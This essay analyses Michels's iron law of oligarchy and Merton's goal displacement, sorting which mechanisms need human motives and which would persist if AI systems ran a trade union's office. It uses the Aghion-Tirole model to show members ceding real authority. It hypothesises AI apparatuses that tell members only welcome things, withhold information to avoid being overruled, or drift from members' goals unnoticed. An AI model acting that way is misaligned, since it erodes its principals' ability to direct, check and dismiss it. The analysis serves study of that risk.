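# Which Mechanisms of Oligarchy Depend on Human Traits and Which Would Transfer to AI

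## Michels, Merton and the question about AI

The iron law of oligarchy is the claim that every large organisation, however democratic its founding rules, comes to be ruled by the few people who run it. The German-born sociologist Robert Michels published it in 1911, after several years in the German Social Democratic Party. In 1940 the American sociologist Robert Merton described a related process in offices, where officials come to follow rules for their own sake and lose sight of their purpose. Both men named several causes. Some are motives and feelings, such as vanity, careerism and members' gratitude to an old leader. Others come from size and the division of labour. For example, someone who does a job full-time knows more about it than people who read a yearly report on it. When people hold the offices, both kinds of cause are present, so there is little need to separate them. The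 distinction matters once AI systems do the officials' work, because they may lack the motives and still do the job full-time.

### Michels and the German Social Democrats

Michels came from a wealthy Cologne family. According to the encyclopedia article *Michels, Robert*, he attended the Social Democratic congresses of 1903, 1904 and 1905 as a young lecturer at Marburg and left the party in 1907. German universities barred him because of his socialist views, despite protests from the sociologist Max Weber, and he took a post in Turin, where he completed *Political Parties* in 1910.

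Michels studied the German Social Democratic Party (SPD), the largest socialist party in the world. It had 722,830 members in August 1910, according to a press cable from Berlin (Papers Past, *Socialism in Germany*, 1910). By the eve of the First World War it had about a million members and 110 of the 397 seats in the German parliament, according to 1914-1918-online's *Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD)*. Nettl (1965), in *The German Social Democratic Party 1890-1914 as a Political Model*, treats it as a party with a mass following and no share in government. Drochon, in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy*, explains that the party claimed to run itself democratically and promised to run the state in the same way. If oligarchy appeared even there, one would expect at least as much of it in parties that had never made such promises.

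Formally, the members controlled the party, since they elected every officer and could dismiss any of them. In *Oligarchy*, an English selection from the book, Michels (1966) reports that in many localities the leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to the party congress, and the ordinary members seldom objected or even noticed. The congresses sent important questions to committees that met in private. Earlier organisations had tried to restrict their delegates. The Italian farm workers' leagues, for example, let nobody negotiate over wages without a written mandate signed by every member, and they opened their accounts to all. Michels thought such rules could work only on a very small scale, and he concluded, "Who says organization, says oligarchy."

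It is doubtful whether this deserves to be called a law. *Michels, Robert* lists ten things that Michels called oligarchy, from the mere emergence of leaders to the absorption of their rivals, and points out that several of his causes were peculiar to workers' organisations, where an official who lost his post faced a return to the factory. Drochon notes that Michels's first-hand experience came largely from the small Marburg branch, whose artisans and printers deferred to university men. Michels's account is also hard to refute, because he could explain revolt as well as obedience. When the Ruhr miners struck in 1905 against the wishes of their union leaders, he put it down to a misunderstanding: the leaders had threatened the coal owners with a strike for months, and the miners took them at their word. He may well have been right about that case.

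Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large organisations tend towards oligarchy but rejects Michels's claim that this is a law. Christiaens (2024), a philosopher who writes on worker cooperatives, reads Michels's book as describing a lasting struggle between oligarchic and democratic pressures, which is close to what Michels wrote on its last page. The weaker claim, that there is a tendency, is enough for the question about AI. If large organisations tend towards oligarchy for identifiable reasons, we can ask which of those reasons depend on human officials.

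Michels's later politics have hurt his reputation. He joined Mussolini's party in 1924, as Christiaens recounts, and took a chair at Perugia in 1927. Smaldone, reviewing Andrew Bonnell's *Robert Michels, Socialism, and Modernity*, reports Bonnell's finding that this turn had its roots in ideas Michels already held as a socialist. That is a reason to be wary of his remarks on the incompetence of the masses, but less of a reason to doubt his claims about mandates and committees, which other people can check.

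### Merton and goal displacement

Weber had stressed the precision and reliability of bureaucracy. Merton's 1940 essay, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957), examined the harm the same discipline can do. One such harm is goal displacement, in which people come to pursue a means, such as a rule or a measure, as an end in itself. His best example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. American law required five years of continuous residence before naturalisation, and the naturalisation bureau held that Balchen had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, even though he went on an American-flagged ship as a member of an American expedition. The officials followed the rule exactly and turned away the kind of applicant it presumably existed to admit. Merton traced such conduct to the structure of the office, but that structure works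 through the feelings it instils in officials, so it is harder to judge whether his account applies to machines than it is for much of what Michels wrote.

### The terms, with a trade union as the example

Oligarchy here means the effective rule of an organisation by a small group that its members cannot in practice direct or remove. This is narrower than Michels's usage. By this definition, a union with a forceful secretary whom the members can and do replace is not an oligarchy.

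| Term | Meaning | In a trade union |
|---|---|---|
| Principals | Those on whose behalf an apparatus acts and who hold the formal right to instruct and dismiss it | The members, who pay dues and vote |
| Apparatus | The standing body of officials, or of AI systems, that prepares and carries out decisions for the principals | The secretary, the lawyers and the office staff |
| Formal authority | The right to decide | The annual congress may dismiss the secretary |
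| Real authority | Effective control over the decision | The secretary drafts the only wage claim on which the congress votes |
| Structural mechanism | A cause of oligarchy that works whatever the motives of those involved, given the organisation's size, division of labour and information flows | Only the secretary has time to learn labour law |
| Leader-side trait | A disposition of those who hold office on which a mechanism relies | The secretary regards the post as his own property |
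| Member-side trait | A disposition of those who are led on which a mechanism relies | Members re-elect an old organiser out of gratitude |
| Indispensability | The condition in which the principals cannot remove the apparatus without a loss they are unwilling to bear | Dismissing the secretary in mid-strike would lose the strike |
| Functional substitute | A non-human cause that does the work a human motive does in the original mechanism | A developer trains a bargaining system to maximise signed settlements, and it favours quick ones, as an ambitious secretary might |
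| Transfer | A mechanism transfers if it would still operate once AI systems replace the human officials and the principals remain human | An AI system replaces the secretary, and the members still cannot follow the law behind its advice |

The labour-law example is close to Michels's own material. Unions of his day already examined candidates for secretary on their legal knowledge and skill at writing letters.

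### The case to be judged

Suppose a large union hands its office work to AI systems. Some answer members' questions and summarise the employers' accounts, while others draft the wage claim, file grievances and pay out strike money. Many of them work at once and pass their results to one another. The members keep every right they had before. They can correct the systems' instructions, reject a draft, or vote to switch everything off and hire people again. The AI systems are then the apparatus and the members are the principals. The question is whether real authority would drift away from the members, as it did when the apparatus consisted of secretaries.

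People also worry about a different case, in which a few people own or command AI systems and use them to rule everyone else. The oligarchs in this case are human, so vanity, ambition and attachment to office can have the same effects as in 1911, and AI is a new instrument for them, much as the party press was for leaders in Michels's time. The two cases can overlap. If the firm that supplies the union's systems can change their behaviour and the members cannot, the firm's managers may hold the real authority, and all the leader-side traits then matter again. A finding about AI systems as an apparatus is therefore no reassurance about the people who supply them.

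### Removing a motive

The test is to remove a motive from the causal chain and see whether the result still follows. Michels applied a version of it near the end of his book. He set aside the leaders' tendency to consolidate their interests, the gratitude of the led and the passivity of the masses, and concluded that the principal remaining cause of oligarchy is the technical indispensability of leadership. This is a conjecture from a thought experiment, because he had no organisation without those motives to observe.

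Merton (1957) gives a general reason to think the procedure is sound. In *Manifest and Latent Functions*, he argues that people's motives for a practice and its consequences "vary independently". Hopi rain ceremonies do not bring rain, but they may hold a scattered group together, which was never their purpose. In the same way, members might lose control of a union even though nobody in its office wanted to take control from them.

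The threat of resignation could still work as a mechanism of oligarchy without the leader's anger or pride. In 1864 a member named Vahlteich proposed a change in the rules of the General Association of German Workers. Ferdinand Lassalle, its president, told the members to protect him from such friction or do without him, and they expelled Vahlteich. A leader without Lassalle's anger and pride might instead offer to resign out of sincere respect for the members' wishes. Michels held that even these offers always end in the members' submission. He could not have known that this always happens, but his reasoning is plausible, because the members give way out of a belief that they cannot manage without the leader, and that belief does not depend on why he offers to leave.

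Often the result will not survive without the motive, and one then has to ask whose motive it was. Michels's list of things to leave out includes both the leaders' consolidation of interests and the members' gratitude and passivity. Replacing the secretary with an AI system removes only what belonged to the secretary. Members who skipped meetings before will presumably go on skipping them. Michels's thought experiment therefore removes more than the arrival of AI would, so it understates what would remain. It is uncertain whether gratitude would remain, because the German members felt it towards men who had suffered under the anti-socialist laws, and we can learn only by observation whether people feel anything like it towards software.

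If the missing motive belonged to the officials, the remaining question is whether something non-human could have the same effect. *Sociocultural Systems*, a sociology text, quotes Merton's theorem that the same function may "be diversely fulfilled by alternative items". A secretary who wants to keep his post may avoid telling the members unwelcome things. An AI system without that wish might do the same if its developer's training rewarded answers that users liked, or if the union renewed only those systems that its members rated highly. The theorem implies only that such substitutes are possible. One has to identify the substitute in each case and show that it produces the same behaviour, since otherwise one could invent a replacement for every motive and claim that every mechanism transfers.

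One weakness of the test is that causes combine. According to *Michels, Robert*, psychological predispositions in Michels's analysis mostly reinforce the organisational causes and occasionally weaken them. Removing ambition may slow the drift to oligarchy without stopping it. It may also remove a check on leaders. Michels observed that old leaders stay in touch with the members largely because they fear younger rivals, and officials without ambition would have no reason to fear each other.

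### Losing control and suffering harm

Even if the test shows that the members would lose control, they might not be worse off. Principals lose control when they can no longer direct or remove the apparatus in practice, and they are harmed when the apparatus uses that position against their interests. Michels imagines a loss of control without harm when he writes that the ideal government would be "an aristocracy of persons at once morally good and technically ...", though he thought such people very hard to find. Members can also come to harm while keeping control. For example, the members of a small union may control everything it does and vote for a strike that ruins them.

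In real cases the two are hard to tell apart. In the summer of 1914 the Social Democratic leadership called for protests against the coming war. On 3 August the party's deputies decided by a clear majority to approve war credits, and the next day they voted for them unanimously, according to 1914-1918-online. Michels's explanation, in Drochon's account, was that the party had become an end in itself and depended on the national state for its existence. The deputies decided without the members, but further evidence is needed to show that they acted against the members' interests, or even against their wishes. Drochon adds that Michels's leaders generally mean well. They put the party's survival first because their livelihoods depend on it.

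The distinction matters for AI because leaders' traits have more to do with harm, while unequal knowledge has more to do with control. An AI apparatus with no livelihood to protect has one less reason to sacrifice its principals, but they may find it just as hard to dismiss. That is a loss even while the apparatus serves them well, because they would need to be able to dismiss it if it stopped.

### What each kind of evidence can show

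The writings of Michels and Merton establish which causes they proposed, but not whether they were right. With a formal model, one can prove that a result follows from assumptions that don't include vanity or ambition, but not that any actual union meets those assumptions. Comparisons of parties, unions and cooperatives give some idea of how often oligarchy appears and under what conditions. However, humans staff all of these bodies, so the comparisons cannot show whether oligarchy would appear without human motives. Experiments on power help answer the narrower question of whether holding office changes people in the way that some of the leader-side explanations require.

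Studies of AI agents in groups come closest to taking human motives out of the apparatus, though an experiment without human principals cannot show people losing control. Evidence about the members' side has to come from how people behave when they rely on AI, for instance whether they keep checking its work. Records of AI systems doing delegated tasks have the advantage of coming from ordinary use, but many causes operate together there and are hard to separate. All the evidence about AI covers a short time. More than forty years passed between Lassalle's threat and Michels's book, and nobody has run an office of AI systems for nearly that long.

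## What Michels attributes to organisation and what to psychology

In Part One of *Political Parties*, Michels deals first with the technical and administrative causes of leadership, then with the psychological ones and then with the intellectual ones. Part Two covers how leaders keep their position, including their hold on the party's money and newspapers. These headings don't separate structural mechanisms from those that depend on human traits. Michels put the threat of resignation among the psychological causes, though he held that it works whatever the leader intends. He put the leaders' indispensability among the intellectual causes but later called it "technical". One therefore has to ask of each mechanism whether it would work without some disposition in the leaders or members.

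The English wording of Michels's book is weak evidence of what he attributed to organisation and what to psychology. Eden and Cedar Paul translated *Political parties* (1915) from the Italian edition, which was itself translated from the German, so a phrase such as "technical indispensability" is a translation of a translation. His examples and the order of his argument are more reliable evidence.

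### Size and the division of labour

Michels starts with practical difficulties that do not depend on any human trait, the first of which is holding meetings. A thousand members can hardly find a hall and travel to it regularly. Ten thousand cannot do it at all, and no speaker could make himself heard by them. Part of this is out of date, but better communication would not give people more time to listen. If each of ten thousand members spoke for five minutes, the debate would last more than a hundred eight-hour days. The encyclopedia article *Iron law of oligarchy* therefore understates the problem when it says the obstacle has so far been a lack of technology that would let large numbers of people meet and debate. Michels sees a similar difficulty in settling disputes, since if Peter wrongs Paul, the other citizens cannot all hurry over to examine the matter.

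Delegation follows from organisation. Michels reports that members of the early English trade unions took turns as delegates or drew lots, but gave this up as the work came to require knowledge and some skill in speaking. In the early days of German socialism, the party's local agent kept his ordinary job and received little or no pay. Later a full-time official replaced him. The members then had to settle for summary reports, while the official got used to deciding important business without asking them. This happened without any change in the rules. An official may decide alone because he is self-important, but he may equally do so because he has work to finish before the next meeting. Delegation therefore doesn't depend on a psychological trait in either leaders or members.

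The same holds for specialisation, which in Michels's account begins when an organisation's duties become too many for anyone to take in at a glance. His most detailed example is the school that the German party opened in Berlin in 1906 to supply competent officials. The party paid the teachers, the party and the unions together paid for the pupils' upkeep, and the pupils' families received an allowance. Of the 141 students Michels counts for 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found posts in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 went back to manual labour. Michels thought that such schools widened the gulf between leaders and masses "without wishing it". His figures support part of this, since about seven in ten of the students ended up on the movement's payroll, but they don't show whether trained officials were less attentive to the members than untrained ones.

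### Knowledge that comes with the office

According to Michels, the socialist deputies entered parliament reluctantly and then had to study taxation and foreign policy, so they learned things that party members with other jobs had no occasion to learn. The members thus created this inequality themselves by giving the deputies posts in which they acquired the knowledge. Dismissing an experienced deputy would then hurt the party, which would lose standing in the country and have to immediately replace someone who had needed years to learn the work.

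Some of what Michels describes here requires intent. Deputies learned in parliament to word questions ambiguously before a vote and to time motions to avoid awkward discussions, and they used the same skills in party meetings. But he also describes deputies who, "whether acting in good faith or in bad", explain simple matters in such technical language that the members can no longer follow. Either way, the members lose their means of checking the deputy. The mechanism therefore doesn't depend on a trait in the leader, although a dishonest leader can make more use of it than an honest one.

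Michels is inconsistent about the members' incompetence, so it is harder to say whether this mechanism depends on a trait of the members. He calls their incompetence "incurable" and derives it from the nature of the mass. Yet in the same chapter he writes that wider education increases people's capacity for control, and that leaders of the well-to-do never have such unrestricted authority as leaders of the poor. If education helps, then part of the incompetence was a lack of schooling among workers around 1900. The rest comes from the division of labour, requires no defect in the members, and would remain among educated people. The members of a lawyers' association, for example, would not know what their negotiators had learned last week unless they spent as much time on the negotiations as the negotiators did.

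### What the members feel towards their leaders

Most people who voted for a socialist party took no part in running it. Michels estimates that between a tenth and a thirtieth of the voters were enrolled members. Fewer still came to meetings, and at the top stood an executive of half a dozen. He concludes that the majority, though it grumbles, is delighted to find people who will look after its affairs, and that the masses have an immense need for guidance. This need is a trait of the members, and he partly explains it by the division of labour, which makes it ever harder to grasp the whole of political life. His numbers would also fit members who had no wish to be led, but who stayed at home because they worked ten hours a day and a single vote rarely changed a result.

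Gratitude depends more plainly on feeling. The leaders had gone to prison or into exile for defending the workers, and Michels writes that members would have thought it ungrateful not to re-elect anyone with long service. When members did turn on an old leader, Michels assumed that a jealous rival was behind it. That assumption lets him explain away nearly any counterexample, since one can usually find a rival. For gratitude to keep a leader in office, members must believe that he gave something up for them, but he need not be vain or ambitious.

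In Michels's account, veneration has a different source from gratitude. Workers revered leaders mainly for their education, and more for their formal culture than for real intellectual merit. This reverence showed in the tone in which they spoke a leader's name and in their indignation when anybody attacked him. Michels adds that the leaders' high opinion of themselves strengthened the members' admiration. Here a trait of the leaders reinforces a mechanism that depends on a trait of the members.

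Michels thought crowds cared much more about a speaker's voice, quickness and jokes than about what he said, and had little respect for a man who worked hard for the party but spoke little. His example is the strike at Ruskin College, Oxford, in March 1909, when by his account the socialist students protested that they were getting too much sociology and logic and too little practice in public speaking. Histories of the college usually attribute the strike to the dismissal of its principal, Dennis Hird, so the example is weak, though the mechanism is familiar. It requires a skill in the leader, which is different from a motive, and a readiness in the members to be moved by that skill.

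### What leaders do to keep their places

Michels writes that a delegate who has held office for some time comes to regard it as his own property, and threatens reprisals if the members refuse to reappoint him. This customary right to office draws on a trait of leaders, but the officials also had a material reason to claim it. As Jacobin points out, workers who became full-time politicians typically ceased to be working class, so if dismissed they would lose their social position as well as a wage. The members also play a part, since an election for one purpose becomes an appointment for life only if they allow it. Without the leader's sense of ownership, members might still re-elect incumbents out of habit, but they would meet less resistance when they wanted someone else.

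Michels describes how German leaders nominated one another in turn as congress delegates, which he compares to a mutual insurance contract. The arrangement depends on traits of both the leaders and the members. The leaders must want the places, or at least want to spare one another a contest, and the members must be too inattentive to object.

According to Michels, leaders who quarrelled with one another still united against the members, and he thought they always won if they stayed united. For example, the party and union leaders disliked the Young Socialist movement at first, but when they found they could not suppress it, they took charge of it by founding a central committee of twelve. The party executive, the unions and the young socialists each had four seats, so the young socialists could never outvote the other two groups together. Michels explains the united front by the leaders'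 long tenure, which makes them a closed caste, though he allows that in France individualism and dogmatism could prevent it. The united front therefore depends on a trait of the leaders, their sense of common interest. Part of their advantage comes from numbers, since a small group can agree much faster than several thousand scattered members, and formal models can express this without any such trait. But the small group still needs some shared reason to agree against the members.

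Control of the press helps leaders through publicity and censorship. A party newspaper makes the leaders' names familiar whatever their motives, even if its editor merely reports their speeches. Michels also describes leaders who forced colleagues they suspected of rebellion to give up independent journals and publish everything in the official ones. The German party forbade its members to write for capitalist newspapers, and its leaders wanted them to avoid privately financed socialist periodicals as well, which Michels puts down to suspicion. Censorship of this kind requires a leader who wants to silence a rival or sincerely believes that dissent endangers the party.

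Michels also writes that the members' direct control weakens as the treasury fills. This could happen without any bad intent, as with the Berlin school, because even an honest treasurer who pays for a school influences who becomes an official and what they learn. Patronage, the handing out of posts in return for support, depends on psychology because it requires a leader who wants loyalty and a follower who wants a job. Michels adds that secure and respected posts attracted the most talented members into the bureaucracy, an effect that depends on their ambition, and that an opposition then lacked the people who could have led it.

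### The threat of resignation

Some of Michels's examples of leaders threatening to resign come from outside party life. King Frederick William IV of Prussia threatened to abdicate whenever the liberals gained ground, and they gave way because his heir, Prince William, was far more reactionary. After William became emperor, Bismarck got his way with him by repeatedly handing in his resignation, since the old man could not direct affairs by himself. An example from party life is the Dutch socialist leader Troelstra, who told his critics that they were injuring his idealism and would drive him into private life.

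These leaders offered to resign in order to keep their positions. Michels names no case in which a leader was plainly sincere, so his claim that sincere offers have the same effect rests on reasoning about how hard it would be for the members to find a replacement.

The Italian socialists provide the best evidence for this. At the party's Bologna congress in 1904, some deputies voted for a reformist resolution against the wishes of most of the members they were supposed to represent. When the members called them to account, the deputies offered to resign. The party's electors hastened to excuse them, because a new election would be expensive and troublesome and the party might lose the seats. The electors would have had the same reasons if the deputies had acted purely from conscience, as some perhaps did. In May 1906 twenty-four of the twenty-seven socialist deputies actually resigned, after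 disagreeing with the rank and file about a general strike, and all but three won re-election. This later case is less clear, because a constituency's electorate is much larger than a party branch and the wider public may have agreed with the deputies about the strike. A trade union secretary usually has no second body of people to appeal to.

Michels calls the threat of resignation infallible, citing recent German history, but this overstates the case. In March 1890 the new emperor, William II, believed he could rule without Bismarck and obliged him to resign. Whether the threat works therefore depends on what the people being threatened believe about their own position, as Michels recognised when he wrote that a leader brings to bear his indispensability, "real or supposed". If the members really cannot replace the leader without serious loss, giving way is sensible and requires no special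 trait in them. If they only imagine this, they give way out of reverence or timidity, and the mechanism does depend on a trait of the members.

### What "Final considerations" leaves out

In a thought experiment in his last chapter, "Final considerations", Michels sets aside the leaders' consolidation of their interests, the members' gratitude and the members' passivity, and is left with technical indispensability as the principal cause of oligarchy. This is the best textual support for a structural reading of the whole book, but it does not exclude all his psychological causes. He does not mention veneration, the love of oratory, or the leader's feeling that he owns his office, though veneration could perhaps be counted with gratitude, and the sense of ownership with the leaders' interests.

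The desire for power is harder to place. *Iron law of oligarchy* quotes a passage in which Michels calls leaders' desire to dominate "universal" and counts it among "elementary psychological facts". If every leader has this desire, it was present in every organisation he had studied, and he could not observe what indispensability does without it. His conclusion may still be right, but setting the other causes aside in thought does not show that indispensability alone could produce oligarchy. Michels claims only that it is the principal cause, which allows that it may depend on others.

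Michels says as much shortly afterwards, where he calls the explanation of oligarchy "partly psychological". The context shows that he means the psychology of the leaders. Leaders first arise spontaneously, he writes, and do their work unpaid and on the side. Later they become professionals, and are then stable and irremovable. The differentiation of tasks begins this process, and qualities that the leaders acquire through their detachment from the mass complete it. The psychological part of the explanation is thus the change that leaders undergo over their lives. Oligarchy depends "still more" on what the English text calls the psychology of organisation itself. Michels explains this phrase as the tactical and technical necessities of any disciplined political body, so it refers to nothing mental despite its name.

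These statements can be combined in two ways. On the first reading, the need for expert leaders is enough to produce oligarchy, and the change in the leaders' character makes it come sooner and last longer. On the second, organisation alone produces professional leaders, but they become irremovable because office has changed them. If the second reading is correct, the step from professional leadership to oligarchy depends on a trait of the leaders.

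The word "completed" supports the reading on which character is decisive, but most of the other evidence supports the structural one. In discussing the deputies' expertise, Michels says that special competence by itself gives a leader security of tenure, and he doesn't mention any change in the leader's character. The political scientist Juan Linz, who wrote the main entry in *Michels, Robert*, reports that Michels was dissatisfied with explanations from motive. According to Linz, Michels's leaders often believe in democracy and depart from it because of the demands of organisation. Linz also points to a chart of the whole theory that appeared in the 1911 German edition but is missing from the English ones. It concentrates on what keeps members from taking an effective part in decisions rather than on manipulation by leaders. But Linz grants that Michels sometimes seemed to think psychological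 predispositions worked independently. The structural reading fits the text better, though Michels never fully committed himself to it. Whether holding office changes people is a question for experiments.

### Whether a leader has to exploit his position

Even if the structural reading is right, indispensability only gives a leader an opportunity, and it seems that somebody must still want to take it. Suppose that a union cannot replace its secretary in the middle of a strike, but he carries out every instruction the members give him and trains anyone who wants to learn his job. It would be odd to call him an oligarch, because the members can still direct him.

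Michels's remark about good and bad faith partly answers this. Members can give instructions only about matters they know of, and they learn of these from the secretary's summary report. By choosing what goes into it, he settles much of what they will decide, however obedient he is. He need not want power for this to happen, as long as his judgement sometimes differs from the one the members would have reached with the same information. The Italian deputies of 1904 may simply have thought the reformist policy was better. This condition is much weaker than vanity or ambition, but it is still a condition on the leader. If he and the fully informed members would always choose alike, the members would still have lost control, but the decisions would be the same.

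A leader's willingness to train others also matters. Michels explains that the Italian farm workers' leagues opened their accounts partly so that any member could learn bookkeeping and take over the leadership when necessary. A leader could have obstructed this to keep his position, or encouraged it if he was selfless, so his motives affect how long he remains indispensable. They have much less effect on whether officials as a group are indispensable. The Berlin school produced dozens of possible successors, which in Michels's view created a caste of people who aspired to command the rank and file. He concedes that a party which cannot do without autocratic leaders "is at least able to change these". Members who can replace one trained official with another keep some power over each of them, even if they can't do without trained officials altogether.

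A leader's intentions have the most effect on how far he pushes his advantage. Bismarck repeatedly threatened to resign to keep the emperor obedient. If a man in the same position had never mentioned resigning, the emperor would have been just as dependent on him but would have made more of his own decisions.

### National character and crowd psychology

Some of Michels's psychology is outdated. He thought that the Germans had an instinct for discipline inherited from the Prussian drill-sergeant, and that only the Rhinelanders, of whom he was one (he came from Cologne), showed somewhat more individuality. He offers no measurements to support this. He does cite a letter in which Marx warned that German workers had to learn to walk by themselves, because officials had controlled them from birth. But Marx was describing their upbringing, which can change.

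Michels's argument depends little on his claim about national character, because his own foreign examples show the same mechanisms without Germans. The English unions gave up drawing lots, and the Italian deputies and Troelstra used the threat of resignation. The claim does help explain why the German party was more oligarchic than the French or Italian one, but Michels could also explain this by organisation. He says that where organisation is stronger there is less applied democracy, and the German party had the most solid structure of any socialist party. Because the strongest organisation and the supposedly most obedient people occur together in his material, he could not tell which made the difference. Comparing many organisations is a better way to find out.

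Michels relied on the French writer Gustave Le Bon for his account of crowds. Le Bon held that people in a crowd become suggestible and lose their critical judgement. Michels describes audiences as hypnotised and says they admire in the orator a magnified image of themselves. His only evidence for either claim is his own impression of meetings. Most of the behaviour he observed can be explained without hypnosis. Members who cannot judge a wage agreement have to judge the person who negotiated it, so they consider how well he speaks, how educated he seems and how long he has served. This shortcut is reasonable, but it fails when a fluent speaker is a poor negotiator. This is a reinterpretation, and Michels would probably have thought it too kind to the masses. It still explains the effect of oratory and the veneration of leaders by a trait of the members, the habit of taking fluency or education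 as a sign of competence, but people have that habit even when they are alone.

Michels's argument from gratitude does not need this kind of revision, because it requires only that leaders have suffered for their members and that the members remember it, and does not depend on crowds or on people being German.

### The mechanisms by the trait they need

The table interprets what Michels wrote about human officials and sorts the mechanisms by what each requires. It does not yet establish which would operate in an apparatus of AI systems. "Neither" means the mechanism needs no particular disposition in leaders or members, although such a disposition may strengthen it.

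| Mechanism | Michels's example | Trait it needs | What remains without the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibility of mass assembly | Ten thousand members cannot meet and debate | Neither | All of it |
| Delegation | English unions give up choosing delegates by lot | Neither | All of it |
| Specialisation | The party school in Berlin | Neither | All of it |
| Expert competence | Deputies learn taxation and foreign policy | Neither | All of it except the deliberate tricks of procedure |
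| Threat or offer of resignation | Italian electors excuse their deputies in 1904 to avoid a new election | Neither if the leader really is indispensable; member-side if the members only suppose it | A sincere offer has the same effect where replacing the leader is costly |
| Control of funds | The party pays for the training of its officials | Neither for ordinary spending; both for patronage | Influence over who becomes an official |
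| Control of the press | Leaders force suspect colleagues out of independent journals | Leader-side for censorship | Publicity for those in office |
| United front of leaders | Party and union leaders outnumber the Young Socialists on their own committee | Leader-side | The ease with which a small group can agree |
| Customary right to office | A delegate regards his office as his property | Both | Re-election out of habit, if only the leader's sense of ownership is missing |
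| Mutual nomination of delegates | German leaders propose one another in rotation | Both | Very little |
| Need for leadership | Only a small fraction of a party's voters join it or attend meetings | Member-side | Absence from meetings for lack of time |
| Gratitude | Members re-elect leaders who went to prison for the cause | Member-side | Nothing |
| Veneration | Members revere leaders for their education | Member-side; the leader's self-esteem adds to it | Very little |
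| Oratory | Audiences prefer a good voice to good work | Member-side, together with a skill in the leader | Very little |

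## Formal models without vanity or ambition

Several of Michels's mechanisms seem to need no particular trait in leaders or members, but that judgement comes from reading his examples and imagining them without the trait. A formal model is a stricter way to leave a trait out, because its author has to write down what the people in it know, want and can do. Vanity cannot affect the result unless the author includes it. A model can show that a cause would be enough to produce oligarchy, but not that the cause operates in any actual union. Every model also gives its agents preferences, which are usually milder than ambition but can have some of the same effects.

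### Weber on officials and their masters

Max Weber made the best-known version of the argument from expertise. In *Economy and Society*, published posthumously in 1922, he wrote that a political master always faces the trained official as an amateur faces an expert, whether the master is a monarch, a parliament, or a people with the right to hold referendums and dismiss its officials. In one of his examples, Frederick the Great's orders to abolish serfdom failed because the officials who had to carry them out ignored them as an amateur's passing ideas. The officials presumably disagreed with the king, since otherwise they had no reason to ignore him, and their knowledge of the administration made it possible to do so.

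Weber's account of official secrecy relies more on motive. He thought that officials widen their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret, and that they resist a parliament's own inquiries. He allowed that some secrecy has a practical purpose, as in diplomacy and military affairs, but held that officials' interest in power extends it much further. In his account, officials know more because of their job, but the widening of that gap depends on what they want.

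He made one exception, for business matters, where he thought private firms know more than the officials who regulate them because a firm that gets its facts wrong may not survive. This suggests that how well people inform themselves depends partly on what they stand to lose if they don't.

### Who decides when only the agent knows

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) start from Weber's observation that officials may control much of the machinery of administration while owning none of it. In their model, a principal can carry out one of several projects that initially look alike, or none. She puts some effort into studying them and learns what each would yield with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. Her agent does the same and succeeds with probability e. He then recommends a project, but she makes the decision and can always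 overrule him.

If the principal has learned what the projects yield, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only the agent knows, he recommends his own favourite and she approves it. Overruling him would be unwise, because some of the other projects would do her serious harm and she cannot tell which. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping. If neither of them knows anything, no project goes ahead. The probability that they have the same favourite is α, which the authors call congruence. In the simplest version, a project that is only the agent's favourite is worth nothing to the principal. The agent's choice then prevails with probability (1 − E)e, and the principal's expected benefit, before the cost of her effort, is

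EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose a union's members, treated as one principal, understand one proposal in ten, while their office understands nine in ten. Then E = 0.1 and e = 0.9.

| Who understands the proposal | Probability | Benefit if goals always coincide (α = 1) | Benefit if they coincide half the time (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The members, who choose | 0.10 | 0.10B | 0.10B |
| Only the office, and the members approve its choice | 0.81 | 0.81B | 0.405B |
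| Nobody | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.91B | 0.505B |

The office decides 81 per cent of cases whatever its goals are, because α does not appear in (1 − E)e. So a perfectly loyal office takes as much control from the members as one that wants something else half the time. With the loyal office, the members fall short of the full benefit by 0.09B, all of it from proposals that nobody understood. With the other office, they lose a further 0.405B.

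The members would still be unwise to dismiss either office without a replacement. If they had no more time for study than before, they would be left with 0.10B. They would lose 0.405B by dismissing the half-congruent office and 0.81B by dismissing the loyal one, so they lose more when the office they dismiss serves them better. However, Aghion and Tirole assume that the principal can choose among many equally suitable agents when she hires. She therefore needs an agent but not a particular one, which fits Michels's remark that a party can at least change its leaders. The model leaves out agents who learn things on the job that no newcomer knows, and who would be harder to replace.

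Congruence also affects how much the principal checks. She gets B if she becomes informed and can expect eαB if she relies on the agent, so becoming informed is worth (1 − eα)B to her. With e = 0.9, that is 0.55B if their goals coincide half the time and only 0.1B if they always coincide. She therefore has less reason to check a trustworthy agent, and E should be lower in the loyal case than in the other. Paying the agent for good results also leads her to supervise less, and it makes him work harder. Both changes increase his real authority.

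This is sensible as long as the principal knows α, as she does in the model. Real members have to estimate it, and those who no longer study the proposals have little to base an estimate on. If the office's goals changed, perhaps because a supplier altered the software that drafts the proposals, members might keep approving the proposals for a long time.

### What the agent has to want

The agent in Aghion and Tirole's model has a private stake in which project is chosen, though he has no vanity. His favourite project gives him a benefit b, which may be perks, new skills, a chance to show his ability, or less work. His incentive to study the projects is (1 − E)b, because his choice counts only when the principal has not learned enough to make her own. If b were zero, he would not study the projects, so e would be zero and he would have no real authority. The full model therefore assumes a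 mild version of the careerism that Michels described.

The 81 per cent figure requires only that the agent know more than the principal, for whatever reason. An official might study the projects out of duty, or a union might use a machine to study them. Either agent must still recommend one project over another, and the choice may come from instructions, training or professional habit. α then measures how often the agent recommends the project that informed members would have chosen, and it can fall below 1 even if the agent wants nothing for itself.

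Secrecy does depend on the stake. Suppose the agent has papers that would help the principal study the projects. If she becomes informed, she chooses her favourite, which on average gives him a fraction β of his full benefit b. If she doesn't, he gets b whenever he has learned enough to make a recommendation, which happens with probability e. He gains from handing over the papers only if β exceeds e. In the simplest version β equals α, so an office with e = 0.9 would withhold the papers if its goals coincided with the members' half the time and share them if they coincided 95 per cent of the time. An official with no love of secrecy or power could therefore withhold information much as Weber described, because an informed superior would overrule him too often.

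An agent with no stake would have no reason to hide the papers or to explain them. If explaining them took any effort, the members might remain as ignorant as if the papers had been hidden.

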